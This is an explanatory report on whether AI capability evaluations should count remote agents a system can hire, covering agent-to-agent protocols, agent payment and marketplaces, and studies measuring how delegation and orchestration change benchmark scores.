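# Whether capability evaluations should count the remote agents a system can hire

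## What a capability evaluation tests, and what hiring changes

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, such as find a flaw in a piece of software or complete a long research project. Developers, government institutes and independent testing firms run these evaluations, often before a system's release, and the results help determine whether the developer releases it and with what safeguards. Most evaluations take one AI model, give it tools that the evaluators chose in advance, and score it on a list of tasks. Outside the test, the same model may also be able to hire other AI systems. Since 2025, shared technical standards have made it easier for one company's AI system to find another company's over the internet, give it a job, pay a few cents and get back the finished work. A test without that option may understate what the system can do in use.

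### Models, agents and scores

A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as text into an output. A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, a developer wraps it in ordinary software, called a scaffold, that carries out the model's commands, feeds the results back to the model and runs it again. The model and scaffold together make an agent.

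A model that fails a task in one scaffold may pass it in a better one, so a score belongs to the model and scaffold together. Evaluators therefore try to bring out all of a model's ability by improving its prompts and tools and giving it more computing time, which they call elicitation. A model's affordances are the things its setting lets it do or use, such as a web browser, a bank account or another AI system. A bank account can help a model get more done without making it more intelligent.

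Scores matter because several leading developers have tied promises to them. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which a developer has promised, or a rule demands, stronger safeguards. A compute threshold is a cruder legal trigger, based on how many operations went into training the model rather than on a test of its ability. If a model scores below its capability threshold, its developer can release it with lighter safeguards. If the score was too low because the test left something out, the public gets a more capable system than those safeguards were built for.

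That worry applies to tests meant to put a bound on danger. Many other tests are benchmarks for comparing products, and the case for counting outside help in those is much weaker. A company choosing between two models for its help desk wants both tested under the same conditions. If both could hand the hard questions to the same third agent, their scores would move closer together and mostly measure that agent's ability. The exception is a product sold as an orchestrator, an agent that splits up a task, chooses helpers and assembles their results, because its buyers are paying for its ability to choose helpers.

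An evaluator trying to bound a model's danger wants to know the most that a determined person could do with it, and such a person will not stick to the test's list of tools. A test that leaves out a resource anyone can buy can therefore underestimate the danger. However, if the hired agent could have done the whole harmful job by itself, withholding the model under test would protect nobody, and a high score would be a poor reason to withhold it.

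### One hire, step by step

A remote agent is an AI agent that another party runs on its own servers and that accepts tasks over the network. Here, hiring means delegating a task, paid or unpaid, to a remote agent that the hiring agent's developer did not supply.

The best-known standard for doing this is the Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A. Google launched it in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The first stable version came out in March 2026. In August, the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which already managed related standards (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for programmers, gives the example of a planning agent that needs a driving route without tolls from Mountain View to San Francisco airport and gives the job to a vendor's agent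 it has never dealt with before.

The planning agent first has to find the vendor. Every A2A agent can publish a description of itself, called an agent card, at a fixed address on its website, so a client that knows the website can fetch the card. Otherwise, the client can search an agent directory, which lists remote agents with their stated skills, prices and addresses. The protocol's discovery guide, *Agent Discovery in A2A*, describes directories that clients can query by skill, tag or provider, but the standard doesn't specify a format for these queries, so each directory works differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, outlines how an orchestrator uses a directory to fetch the cards, match each part of the task to the agent whose description fits best, and send out the work, without a programmer having to assign the parts in advance.

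Next the planning agent reads the card, which the provider writes. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference list of the protocol's data fields, requires a name, a description, a version number, network addresses, the accepted input and output formats, and a list of skills, each with its own description and search tags. It defines skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at". No standard field is for the underlying model, a price or a test result. Signing the card cryptographically is optional, according to *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security study of the protocol. A valid signature shows where the card came from and that nobody has altered it, but not that the agent can do the work.

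The planning agent then sends its request as a message in plain language, with files or data attached if needed. The vendor's server may answer immediately or open a numbered task and report its status as it moves from submitted to working to completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The server can also pause the task to ask for more information or a login. By default the planning agent waits for the result, but for longer work, such as twenty minutes of research, the protocol also lets it check back later or receive a notice when the work is done.

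A2A's basic objects are the card, the task, the message and the result, so payment needs another standard. One widely used method is x402, named after an old, rarely used web code meaning "Payment Required". *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes a sequence in which no person approves the purchase. The buyer's software asks for something, the server replies with a price, and the buyer's software repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay. A go-between checks the authorization and records the payment on a blockchain, a public ledger.

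Finally, the vendor returns the route, which A2A calls an artifact. The planning agent sees the card, the task number, the changes of state and the artifact. It does not see the vendor's model, tools, memory or plan because, as Ghumare explains, the protocol treats the remote agent as opaque. An evaluator reading the log afterwards could tell that someone found a route, but not which model found it or whether the vendor had hired someone else in turn.

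### Tools, installed code and copies

Evaluations have long allowed tools such as calculators and databases. These carry out defined operations, and the model under test still has to work out what to ask and how to interpret the answer. When a system hires a remote agent, someone else's model does part of that work. The technical standards make roughly the same distinction, with the Model Context Protocol (MCP) covering an agent's use of tools and A2A covering delegation. But an evaluator cannot rely on how a provider labels its service. *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A* (Lane, 2026) reports several providers whose agent cards lead to MCP servers, and a provider could put a strong model behind something it lists as a tool.

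Installing code also differs from hiring a remote agent. OpenClaw, an AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, has a public registry of "skills". *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) describes these as natural-language instructions that direct an agent toward actions such as running commands or using files and passwords. The number of listings nearly doubled in 91 days. An agent that installs a skill gains know-how but still does the work with its own model on its own machine. Evaluators can read the skill, save a copy and run the same test next year. They can't do any of this with a remote agent, and the provider may change the model behind it overnight.

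An agent can also start copies of itself. Copies let it do more work at once, which can matter a lot on long tasks, but they all have the same weights and so the same gaps in knowledge. The developer controls the copies and can allow any number of them in a test as part of ordinary elicitation. A remote agent may run a better model, or one trained for a specialty. It may also have resources that the first agent could not produce by thinking longer. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of scientific agents that pay other agents for access to private data, simulators and research tools.

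### The market in 2026

Marketplaces for this kind of work already exist. The crypto exchange OKX opened one, OKX AI, as a beta on June 30, 2026. A company representative pitched it to the press as "Upwork for Agents", after the website where people hire freelancers, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Builders list their agents' services and prices there. An agent that needs a job done can post it, choose who will do it, and pay on delivery. Payment is in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar. Complex jobs go through an escrow contract, and standard services charge per call. Each agent keeps one identity, so its reputation carries over between jobs.

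*Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) adds that fifty early providers took part in a private trial, and that programmers can connect the marketplace to general-purpose agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* mentions two early offers, both modest: the security firm CertiK checks the safety of crypto wallets and tokens, and CoinAnk sells live market data by the query. Both look more like tools than like contractors that could take on a hard problem for an agent.

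PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) reported that OKX's marketing chief thinks commerce between agents could be worth a trillion dollars within five years. The Block's report on the launch gives no count of completed jobs to compare with that forecast. Better numbers exist for the wider market because much of it runs on public blockchains.

One source of agents to hire is ERC-8004, a public blockchain register where anyone can list an agent. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 entries on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, but most were placeholders. Only 3 percent on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description and at least one working address, which left about 12,000 agents that a client could have reached. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4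 Agent Economy*, found 386,665 entries on 26 networks in August, but their figure for Base is about 10,000 lower than the one from May, so the raw totals are unreliable.

Agent cards are rarer still. Lane checked 20,185 websites from a catalog of software service companies and found 65 providers with a card, about 0.3 percent. He judged only ten fully valid. That count is probably too low, since he marked cards down for a field, supportedInterfaces, that Google Cloud's list requires in version 1.

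On the demand side, Jin and colleagues recorded 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, averaging five and a half cents and totaling about $639,000. Much of this has nothing to do with agents, and a simple script can make the same payment and leave the same trace. Hodge, who writes for the blockchain-analytics company TRM Labs, tried to separate agents from scripts. He began with $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025, removed about half as unlikely to be real commerce, and then looked for payers that behave like agents, for instance by paying varying amounts. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the remaining money passed, depending on how strict the test was. He puts agents' spending at roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month. This method may miss agents that always buy the same thing at the same price, but the total also includes purchases of data and computing as well as hires.

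Delegation inside and between companies leaves no public record and could be much larger than hiring on public markets. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei's phone assistant uses the A2A protocol to hand long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps. The foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its success, and it doesn't report how many tasks are delegated. On public markets, it is fairly clear that any agent with a digital wallet can hire other agents, but few do.

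### Three candidate answers

Suppose a model solves four of ten tasks when it cannot delegate to other models, for a solo score of 40 percent. With ten dollars to spend and a pool, meaning a set of models or agents it can call on, it solves six, so its score with hiring is 60 percent. Choosing the best helper for every task would have solved eight, so the oracle ceiling is 80 percent. A user with the same pool but without the model would have solved five, so the model's marginal contribution is one task. If the developer has promised stronger safeguards at 50 percent, whether it must add them depends on which of these numbers it has to use.

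Evaluators could exclude outside agents entirely. This keeps the test cheap and repeatable, and it measures a capability that clearly belongs to the model. But it assumes that users will keep the model as isolated as the evaluators did.

Going to the other extreme and counting every agent a system could hire would be impractical, though it sounds like the cautious choice for a test meant to bound danger. Nobody can list all those agents, and the list would be out of date within days. The scores would also be nearly useless for telling models apart, because a weak model that can write a clear request and pay for it would score close to the best agent on the market.

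Alternatively, evaluators could count a stated pool of remote agents under a stated budget and publish the result next to the system's solo score. They could host the pool themselves without access to the open internet (a closed pool), or let the model hire real vendors on the open internet up to a spending limit. Either way, the score applies only to those agents and that budget, and the evaluators have to defend their choice of both.

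## How much access to other models changes a score

Most evidence on how much hiring can change a score comes from experiments in which one model can call other models that the experimenters picked. Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested several models in *ToolOrchestra* with no tools, with basic tools, and with basic tools plus a pool of other models. The team, from NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong, also trained a small model to choose and direct helpers.

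### Training a small orchestrator

The tasks came from three benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of very hard questions from many academic fields. FRAMES contains questions that require facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, a model handles customer requests for an airline, a shop or a telecom company and must call the right functions, for example to look up a flight.

The basic tools were web search, a local search index, a program that runs Python code, and functions for particular tasks. The pool held four general-purpose models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B), two math models and a coding model. The model in charge could also have GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini write code.

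All of these shared a single interface. Every entry, whether a search engine or GPT-5, had a name, a description and a list of parameters to fill in, so consulting GPT-5 took the same kind of command as running a search. To describe a helper model, the experimenters ran it on ten sample tasks and had another model write up its strengths and weaknesses. The entry for Qwen3-32B, for instance, lists biology as a strength and exact chemical names as a weakness. The model in charge had up to 50 turns per task. In each turn, it could reason, make a call and read the result.

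For their own orchestrator, Orchestrator-8B, the experimenters started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the better-rewarded behavior more likely. For every attempt they recorded how often the model called each tool, whether its answer was right, what it spent and how long it took. They rescaled each quantity to between 0 and 1 within a batch of attempts, with 1 for the cheapest and for the fastest. They then multiplied each rescaled value m by a weight p, which stands for how much a user cares about it, and added up the results:

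reward = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong.

Suppose a user cares only about correctness and cost, and cares about them equally. In a batch with some right and some wrong answers, a right answer earns 2 if it was the cheapest attempt and 1 if it was the most expensive. A wrong answer earns 0 however cheap it was, so the model can't do well by giving up to save money. Weights on individual tools cover other preferences. For example, if an employee with confidential files wants to avoid outside services, the weights favor local search and models the company can run itself.

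During training, the experimenters then compared each attempt with others at the same task, subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Training made attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The experimenters also varied the available tools and their prices from task to task, so that the model couldn't succeed by learning one fixed routine.

### The results on Humanity's Last Exam

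The table gives the percentage of HLE questions that each model answered correctly. The last column comes from a second experiment with a different pool.

| Model in charge | No tools | Basic tools | Basic tools and first pool | Basic tools and second pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.7 | 30.6 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.2 | 14.0 | 32.8 | 14.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 11.7 | 19.8 | 34.6 | 17.8 |
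| GPT-5 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 21.2 | 16.4 |
| Orchestrator-8B | – | – | 37.1 | 22.0 |

With the first pool, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 4.7 to 30.6 percent. GPT-5 probably accounts for much of that rise, since Qwen3-8B called it an average of six times per task across the three benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 35.1 percent with only the basic tools, so using it directly would have given a better score for about a tenth more money. An evaluator who saw only the 30.6 percent could easily mistake it for a measure of Qwen3-8B's own ability, and which model the score should be attributed to is a separate question.

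After training to delegate to other models, the same small model, now called Orchestrator-8B, scored 37.1 percent, two points above GPT-5 with basic tools, and called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task. Averaged over HLE and FRAMES, it cost 9.2 cents a question against 30.2 cents for GPT-5, a saving that is more impressive than the two-point gain.

GPT-5's own score fell from 35.1 percent without the pool to 21.2 percent with it, lower than the 23.4 percent it scored with no tools. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to a bias toward models from its own family. As orchestrator, GPT-5 called GPT-5-mini, a smaller and weaker version of itself, 5.6 times per task and GPT-5 only 2.7 times. The instructions may also have contributed. In a pilot study with the same prompt template, the experimenters told models to get the best results at the lowest cost, and GPT-5's spending did fall, from 30.2 to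 17.8 cents.

But neither explanation fits the second pool, which did not include GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 spent far more with this pool, 81.3 cents a question, yet its score dropped further, to 16.4 percent. It still had the basic tools with which it had scored 35.1 percent. The simplest explanation for both results is that GPT-5 delegated questions it would have answered better itself.

By contrast, *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) found that GPT-5 directing three models beat GPT-5 alone on numerous tasks, even though it chose among them using mistaken assumptions about which was good at what. An evaluator trying to estimate the most harm a system could do should not treat a lower score with delegation as reassuring, because anyone who wants GPT-5's full ability can turn delegation off.

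### How much the pool matters

The second pool replaced GPT-5 and the other helper models with new ones, including Claude Opus 4.1, o3-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. Orchestrator-8B was not trained with any of these models. Its score fell from 37.1 to 22.0 percent, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 30.6 to 12.6 percent.

The strongest helper in this pool was probably Claude Opus 4.1, which scored 19.8 percent with basic tools. Orchestrator-8B scored about two points higher, and it had also beaten GPT-5 by two points in the first experiment. Untrained Qwen3-8B scored well below the best helper both times. In these tests, the best helper's own score predicted the result quite well, and orchestration skill moved the result up or down by a few points.

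The pool of models that scores highest may not be the one that gains the most from orchestration. *OrchSLM* (2026) tested many combinations of small models on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The highest-scoring pool reached 44.3 percent, only 2 points more than a simple method of choosing between the same models. Another pool reached 43.3 percent, but this was 11 points more than the simple method achieved with that pool. An evaluator could therefore report a small or a large benefit from delegation, depending on the pool, with almost the same final score.

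The NVIDIA figures are for 2025 models and HLE questions without images, so they are useful for comparing conditions but not as a guide to what AI can do now. In *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 without tools scores from about 53 percent at its lowest effort setting to about 61 percent at its highest. Within a year, a single model had overtaken the trained orchestrator and its whole pool. The lowest setting costs around 30 cents a question, about the same as GPT-5 with basic tools in the NVIDIA experiment.

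### Asking a stronger model for advice

A model can also keep the task and ask a stronger model what to do next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a tool for this in *The advisor strategy* (April 2026). In its terms, the cheaper model that does the work is the executor and the stronger one is the advisor.

The executor decides when to consult the advisor but doesn't write the question. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole record of the task so far, including the instructions, tool results and everything the executor has written. The advisor has no tools and returns only a plan or a correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The executor then continues the task.

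Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 19.7 percent alone on BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web. With Opus 4.6 as its advisor, it scored 41.2 percent. This was 29 percent below the score of the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 working alone, but it cost 85 percent less.

Sonnet 4.6 scored only 2.7 percentage points higher with the same advisor on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in nine languages, while its cost per task fell by 11.9 percent. The advisor may not account for all of that gain. Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, and it used Anthropic's suggested coding prompt only when it had the advisor.

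The two benchmarks differ, so these results alone can't show that weaker models benefit more. But Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the current documentation, says that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. It also shows that the timing of the executor's requests matters. A reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 points in one internal evaluation. On tasks where executors normally waited until their seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. A stronger set of instructions raised Haiku's coding results by about 7.5 points, while a close variant lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4. Evaluators who want a fair score for a system that can hire other models will therefore have to put some elicitation effort into delegation itself.

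The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports later figures from Anthropic for a stronger model, Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5 as its advisor, Sonnet 5 reached about 92 percent of Fable 5's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, at 63 percent of the cost. When Fable 5 planned the work and Sonnet 5 agents carried it out, they reached 96 percent of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp at 46 percent of the cost. On a fixed budget, halving the cost of each attempt can matter more than losing 4 percent of the performance.

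### Can a team beat its best member?

Results from 2026 suggest that evaluators could use a strong model's solo score as a rough ceiling on what a weaker model can score by hiring it, though this ceiling would sometimes be a few points too low.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two orchestrators, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra, that the company trained to direct a pool of models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Fugu picks one model at a time. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps, assigns each step to a model and specifies which earlier results that model receives. On SWE-bench Pro, Fugu-Ultra scored 73.7 percent, against 69.2 for Opus 4.8, the best of those three models. On HLE it led by only 0.2 points, 50.0 against 49.8.

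Across the report's eleven benchmarks, Fugu-Ultra beat the best of the three individual models on seven, tied on one and lost on three. The simpler Fugu scored 59.0 percent on SWE-bench Pro, ten points below Opus 4.8 alone. Most scores for the individual models come from their developers, whose test setups may have differed from Sakana's, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

Sakana also tested Fugu-Ultra on a task closer to the ones that worry evaluators, which was to improve the training of a small language model in 123 experiments. Fugu-Ultra got the best average result of four systems, but its lead over the next best was smaller than the variation between its own runs.

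A system can also improve on its solo score by splitting up the work, without using other models. In *AOrchestra* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 49 percent working alone in a standard scaffold. It scored 80 percent when it could divide each task and assign the parts to copies of itself, but only 72 percent when it could choose from a mixed pool of models. When a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, directed the same Gemini model, the score was 57 percent. Someone who compared only the solo and mixed-pool scores would attribute a 23-point gain to access to other models, even though Gemini did better with copies alone.

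A team of agents can give a wrong answer even when one of its members has the right one. *OrchestraBench* (2026) cites a test on the hardest GPQA questions in which at least one agent was right 95.5 percent of the time, but the orchestrated team was right only 87.4 percent of the time.

### How delegation goes wrong

Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, isolated the effect of delegating a task by using the same model as orchestrator and helper. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the publication years of books or the growth rates of economies. In one condition, the model searched the web itself. In another, it could answer from memory or delegate to a copy that could search. Delegation did worse in 22 of 32 comparisons, better in 7 and equally well in 3.

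The losses were largest for facts too recent to be in the model's training data. On growth rates for 2025, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 89 percent when it did its own searching to 43 percent when it could delegate, and to 35 percent when it had to delegate. This is a bad sign for hiring, because an agent has the most reason to hire when it lacks the knowledge it needs.

One cause was that orchestrators added wrong assumptions to their requests. GPT-5 had to find the publication year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, but it asked its helper for the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name. The helper correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which didn't answer the original question. Orchestrators also lost information because they saw only the helper's final answer. When a website blocked access, a model that searched for itself still got the fact right about 73 percent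 of the time, compared with 52 to 54 percent when it delegated. Telling helpers to report such failures brought only limited gains.

The problem also affects newer and stronger models. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, first as single agents and then as teams with a planner, specialists and a verifier, with the same model in every role. The team structure added about 23 points to the scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at four times the cost. Working alone, GPT-5.5 answered more than half the tasks without looking at any data, which a planner that required evidence largely prevented. Giving a single GPT-5.5 agent as many calls as the team closed at most 37 percent of the gap.

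The three best models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, already checked the data when working alone. The team structure lowered their scores by 5 points and raised spending by about 70 percent. The verifier approved 87 percent of their wrong answers and sometimes blocked right ones. Working alone, GPT-6 Astra needed four calls to work out whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. When it worked with the team, the verifier rejected a table because the label read "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls GPT-6 Astra reported that the answer could not be determined.

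Many weak models can't delegate reliably. In *The Harness Effect* (2026), only the two strongest of six models handed work to sub-agents reliably enough to be useful, scoring about 0.85, while the fast, cheap models scored 0.42 to 0.45. Qwen3-8B's large gain in the NVIDIA experiment is consistent with this, since sending most questions to GPT-5 takes little skill.

How often a model delegates is also a poor sign of how much it gains. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started sub-agents in 89 percent of its runs on accounting tasks, but the scaffold in which it did so changed its score by less than a point. Raising its budget from $1 to $50 a task added 43 points. An evaluator who lets a model hire other agents and also raises its budget could easily attribute the budget's effect to the hiring.

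### Known models and strangers

In all these experiments, the researchers or developers chose the pool of models and usually knew a lot about it. Su and colleagues gave their orchestrator descriptions of the helpers, including their weaknesses, based on trial runs. Sakana AI ran every model in Fugu's pool repeatedly on its training questions to learn which models did best on which questions. Anthropic accepts only its own models as advisors, and only if they are at least as capable as the executor.

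An agent hiring from a directory has none of this help and must rely on the provider's own card. A remote agent also sees only what the client sends, whereas an advisor gets the full record of the task. So the gains should be smaller on an open market than in the laboratory, and the losses from bad handovers should be larger.

The gains could also be larger for some tasks. The pools consisted mostly of general-purpose models, along with a few specialists in math and code. None of these experiments tested an outside agent with private data or a rare simulator, or one whose owner had removed its safeguards. Those agents may matter most to an evaluator concerned with dangerous capabilities, and a frontier model's solo score doesn't set an upper limit on what a system could do with their help.

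## How to measure capability when hiring is allowed

The solo score, the score with hiring and the oracle ceiling can be written more exactly for an agent A that either solves or fails each task in a test:

- S(A) is its solo score.
- S(A | P, B) is its score with hiring from a pool P on a budget B.
- If p(m, i) is the chance that agent m solves task i within the budget, the oracle ceiling is the average over all tasks of the largest p(m, i) among A and the members of P.

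The score with hiring and the ceiling can't be interpreted until the evaluator states P and B. NVIDIA's trained orchestrator, for instance, lost 15 points on HLE when its pool changed. Adding an agent to the pool can raise the ceiling but never lower it, because a perfect chooser ignores bad helpers. The actual score can still fall, because the orchestrator has more ways to choose badly. An evaluator could therefore make an orchestrator look worse at choosing, relative to its ceiling, just by adding models.

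The budget must be defined just as carefully. Even a brilliant specialist adds nothing to the score if one job costs more than B. "Ten dollars a task" can mean a hard limit of $10 on each of 100 tasks or a total of $1,000 for the whole test. Only the second lets an agent save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, makes this point in a 2026 note on capability metrics and adds that spending should include every cost. For hiring, that means A's own computing as well as the helpers' fees.

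### A worked example

Suppose the test has 100 tasks and the pool holds one helper, H. A solves 50 tasks alone and H solves 60, with 35 in common.

| | H solves | H fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A solves | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| A fails | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

At least one of them solves 35 + 15 + 25 = 75 tasks, so the ceiling is 75.

Suppose A now decides what to delegate. It hands over 30 of the 50 tasks it would fail and, by mistake, 10 of the 50 it would have solved. H solves half of the tasks that A fails and 70 percent of the tasks that A solves. If those rates hold for the tasks A hands over, A gains 15 tasks from the 30 and loses 3 from the 10. The score with hiring is 50 + 15 − 3 = 62, compared with 60 if A sent everything to H.

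So hiring raises the score 12 points above what A gets alone, but only 2 points above what H gets alone. A's choice of tasks matters. If it had picked 40 at random, 20 from each row, it would have gained 10 and lost 6, for a score of 54. On average, A gains half a task for each one it delegates that it would have failed, and loses 0.3 of a task for each one it would have solved. Delegating therefore raises its score as long as it would have failed more than three-eighths of the tasks it hands over. That threshold is low, which is one reason weak models can gain so much from strong helpers without much skill at delegating.

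But the two-point lead over H is fragile. If careless requests spoil one in ten of H's correct answers, H returns 19.8 right answers instead of 22, and the score drops to 59.8. A user would then do slightly better by going to H directly. The assumption that H's rates carry over may also be too optimistic, since A might delegate the hardest of the tasks it fails.

To reach 75, A would have to hand over all the tasks it would fail and keep the rest. Current models can't predict their own failures that accurately. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to forecast their chance of fixing each of 93 software bugs before they tried. The models' actual success rates were all close to 80 percent, but their average forecasts ranged from 61 to 93 percent. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecast better than someone who gave the average success rate every time. The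 models were even worse at forecasting their token use. GPT-5.2 expected to use about 2,900 tokens per task and used about 25,000. Errors that large make it hard for an agent to decide whether a hire is worth the price.

On 50 of these tasks, the best single model solved 37. Choosing the best of the six models for each task would have solved 42, only five more, because the models mostly fix the same bugs. Showing the models their past results made their forecasts somewhat better but barely improved the outcome of simulated auctions for the work.

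### DecisionBench

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured delegation on a larger scale. Its pool had 11 models from seven companies, ranging from Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small models such as MiniMax-M2.5. Each model took a turn as orchestrator, with the other ten as possible helpers.

The tasks came from three suites. GAIA asks questions that require web searches and other tools. τ-bench is an earlier version of the customer-service test τ²-Bench. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right functions over several turns of conversation. The researchers used a fifth of the tasks to find out what each model was good at and kept the other 425 for the test. Testing 11 models under five conditions gave 23,375 task instances.

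An orchestrator delegated a subtask by calling a tool named call_model with a helper's name, a description of the subtask and a dollar limit. The helper saw only that description, as a hired stranger would. The orchestrator could make up to ten calls per task.

The five conditions gave the orchestrator different information about its helpers. One gave only their names. In three others, the instructions included a description of each helper, and the orchestrator could look up a fuller profile. The descriptions were based on public claims about the models in one condition, pass rates in the trial tasks in another, and reviews of the trial runs by two outside models in the third. In the last condition, the pass rates were available only on request. The table gives average scores in percent. Its last column gives the share of delegations that went to the best helper, meaning the one with the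 highest trial pass rate on the skill the orchestrator had mostly been using.

| Information about helpers | GAIA | τ-bench | BFCL | Best helper chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 40.7 | 69.5 | 53.6 | 14.2 |
| Public claims | 39.5 | 69.6 | 53.1 | 7.5 |
| Pass rates | 40.3 | 67.2 | 53.3 | 20.8 |
| Reviews by other models | 39.3 | 69.2 | 52.9 | 15.5 |
| Pass rates, on request only | 40.8 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 29.5 |
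| Oracle ceiling | 67.5 | 84.8 | 84.9 | – |

Average scores hardly changed, and none of the differences from the names-only condition was statistically significant in the pooled analysis. How often orchestrators chose the correct helper varied a lot, from 7.5 to 29.5 percent. A random choice among ten helpers would be correct about 10 percent of the time, so orchestrators that read public claims did no better than chance. This is discouraging for hiring from directories, which often provide only the provider's own claims.

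Gao and colleagues conclude that a test of final scores alone would miss real differences in orchestration. That's true, but the differences in this case may have mattered little. With names only, orchestrators delegated 0.41 times per task on GAIA, 0.17 on BFCL and 0.02 on τ-bench, so even perfect choices could have changed few results. They delegated even less when the pass rates were available on request. The 29.5 percent represents about 36 good choices out of 122 calls, and the 14.2 percent about 48 out of 339, so the orchestrators may have become more cautious rather than better at choosing. In every condition except names only, their instructions also told them not to delegate unless the gain justified the cost.

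The flat averages also obscure large changes in individual models' scores. When pass rates were available on request, Gemini 3 Flash rose from 40.6 to 57.1 percent on GAIA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 4.5 to 6.8 points below its 31.6 percent baseline in all four conditions that gave it information. An evaluator therefore has to test the particular model rather than rely on an average over orchestrators.

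The ceiling is 15 to 31 points above the measured scores. To calculate it, the researchers identified the main skill required by each task in the names-only condition and assumed that the orchestrator had given the whole task to the best helper for that skill. They assumed that this helper would succeed as often as it had in the trial tasks, lose nothing in the handover, and require no effort from the orchestrator. If helpers achieved only 70 percent of their trial success rates, the gap would shrink to between 6 and 19 points.

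Most of the gap probably comes from replacing weak models with strong ones. On GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 could have gone from 17 to 80 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was already at about 93 percent and had almost nothing to gain. Sending every GAIA question to Gemini 3.1 Pro would have beaten the average "ceiling" of 67.5 percent. A useful report would therefore give the score of the best single member of the pool alongside the ceiling, as Fradkin and Krishnan did.

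DecisionBench also lacks a full condition without delegation. Gao and colleagues argue that the names-only scores are a good substitute on τ-bench and BFCL, where orchestrators rarely delegated. This is reasonable for those two suites but not for GAIA. The benchmark estimates a ceiling and the score with hiring under five conditions, but not the solo score needed to measure how much hiring added.

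### Comparing with the solo score

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included a solo baseline. It tested eight models on 166 office tasks, such as surveying research papers and preparing a presentation. Each model worked alone and then with specialized sub-agents that it could start itself. These sub-agents were part of the same software, but the method would also suit agents hired from outside.

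The researchers marked 89 tasks where a good orchestrator should delegate and 77 where it should not, which let them count both missed and needless delegations. In the worked example, A kept 20 of the 50 tasks it would fail and delegated 10 of the 50 it would solve, so its error rates were 40 and 20 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to delegate in 8 percent of the tasks that called for it but delegated in 94 percent of those that didn't. With delegation, it solved fewer tasks than it did alone and cost $4.20 more per task. Kimi K3 failed to delegate in half of the tasks that called for it and delegated needlessly in 17 percent of the others. It was the only model to solve more tasks at a lower cost, with a success rate about 10 points above its solo score.

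The labels reflect which tasks the annotators thought could be split up efficiently, not which tasks a model would fail alone. The study's "oracle" condition gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the annotators' ideal plan for each task. On the tasks it delegated, the model succeeded about as often as it did alone. On the delegated tasks it solved, it took about 13 percent fewer steps but spent about three times as much. An ideal plan for dividing work is therefore very different from an oracle ceiling, which assumes that someone knows in advance which agent will succeed.

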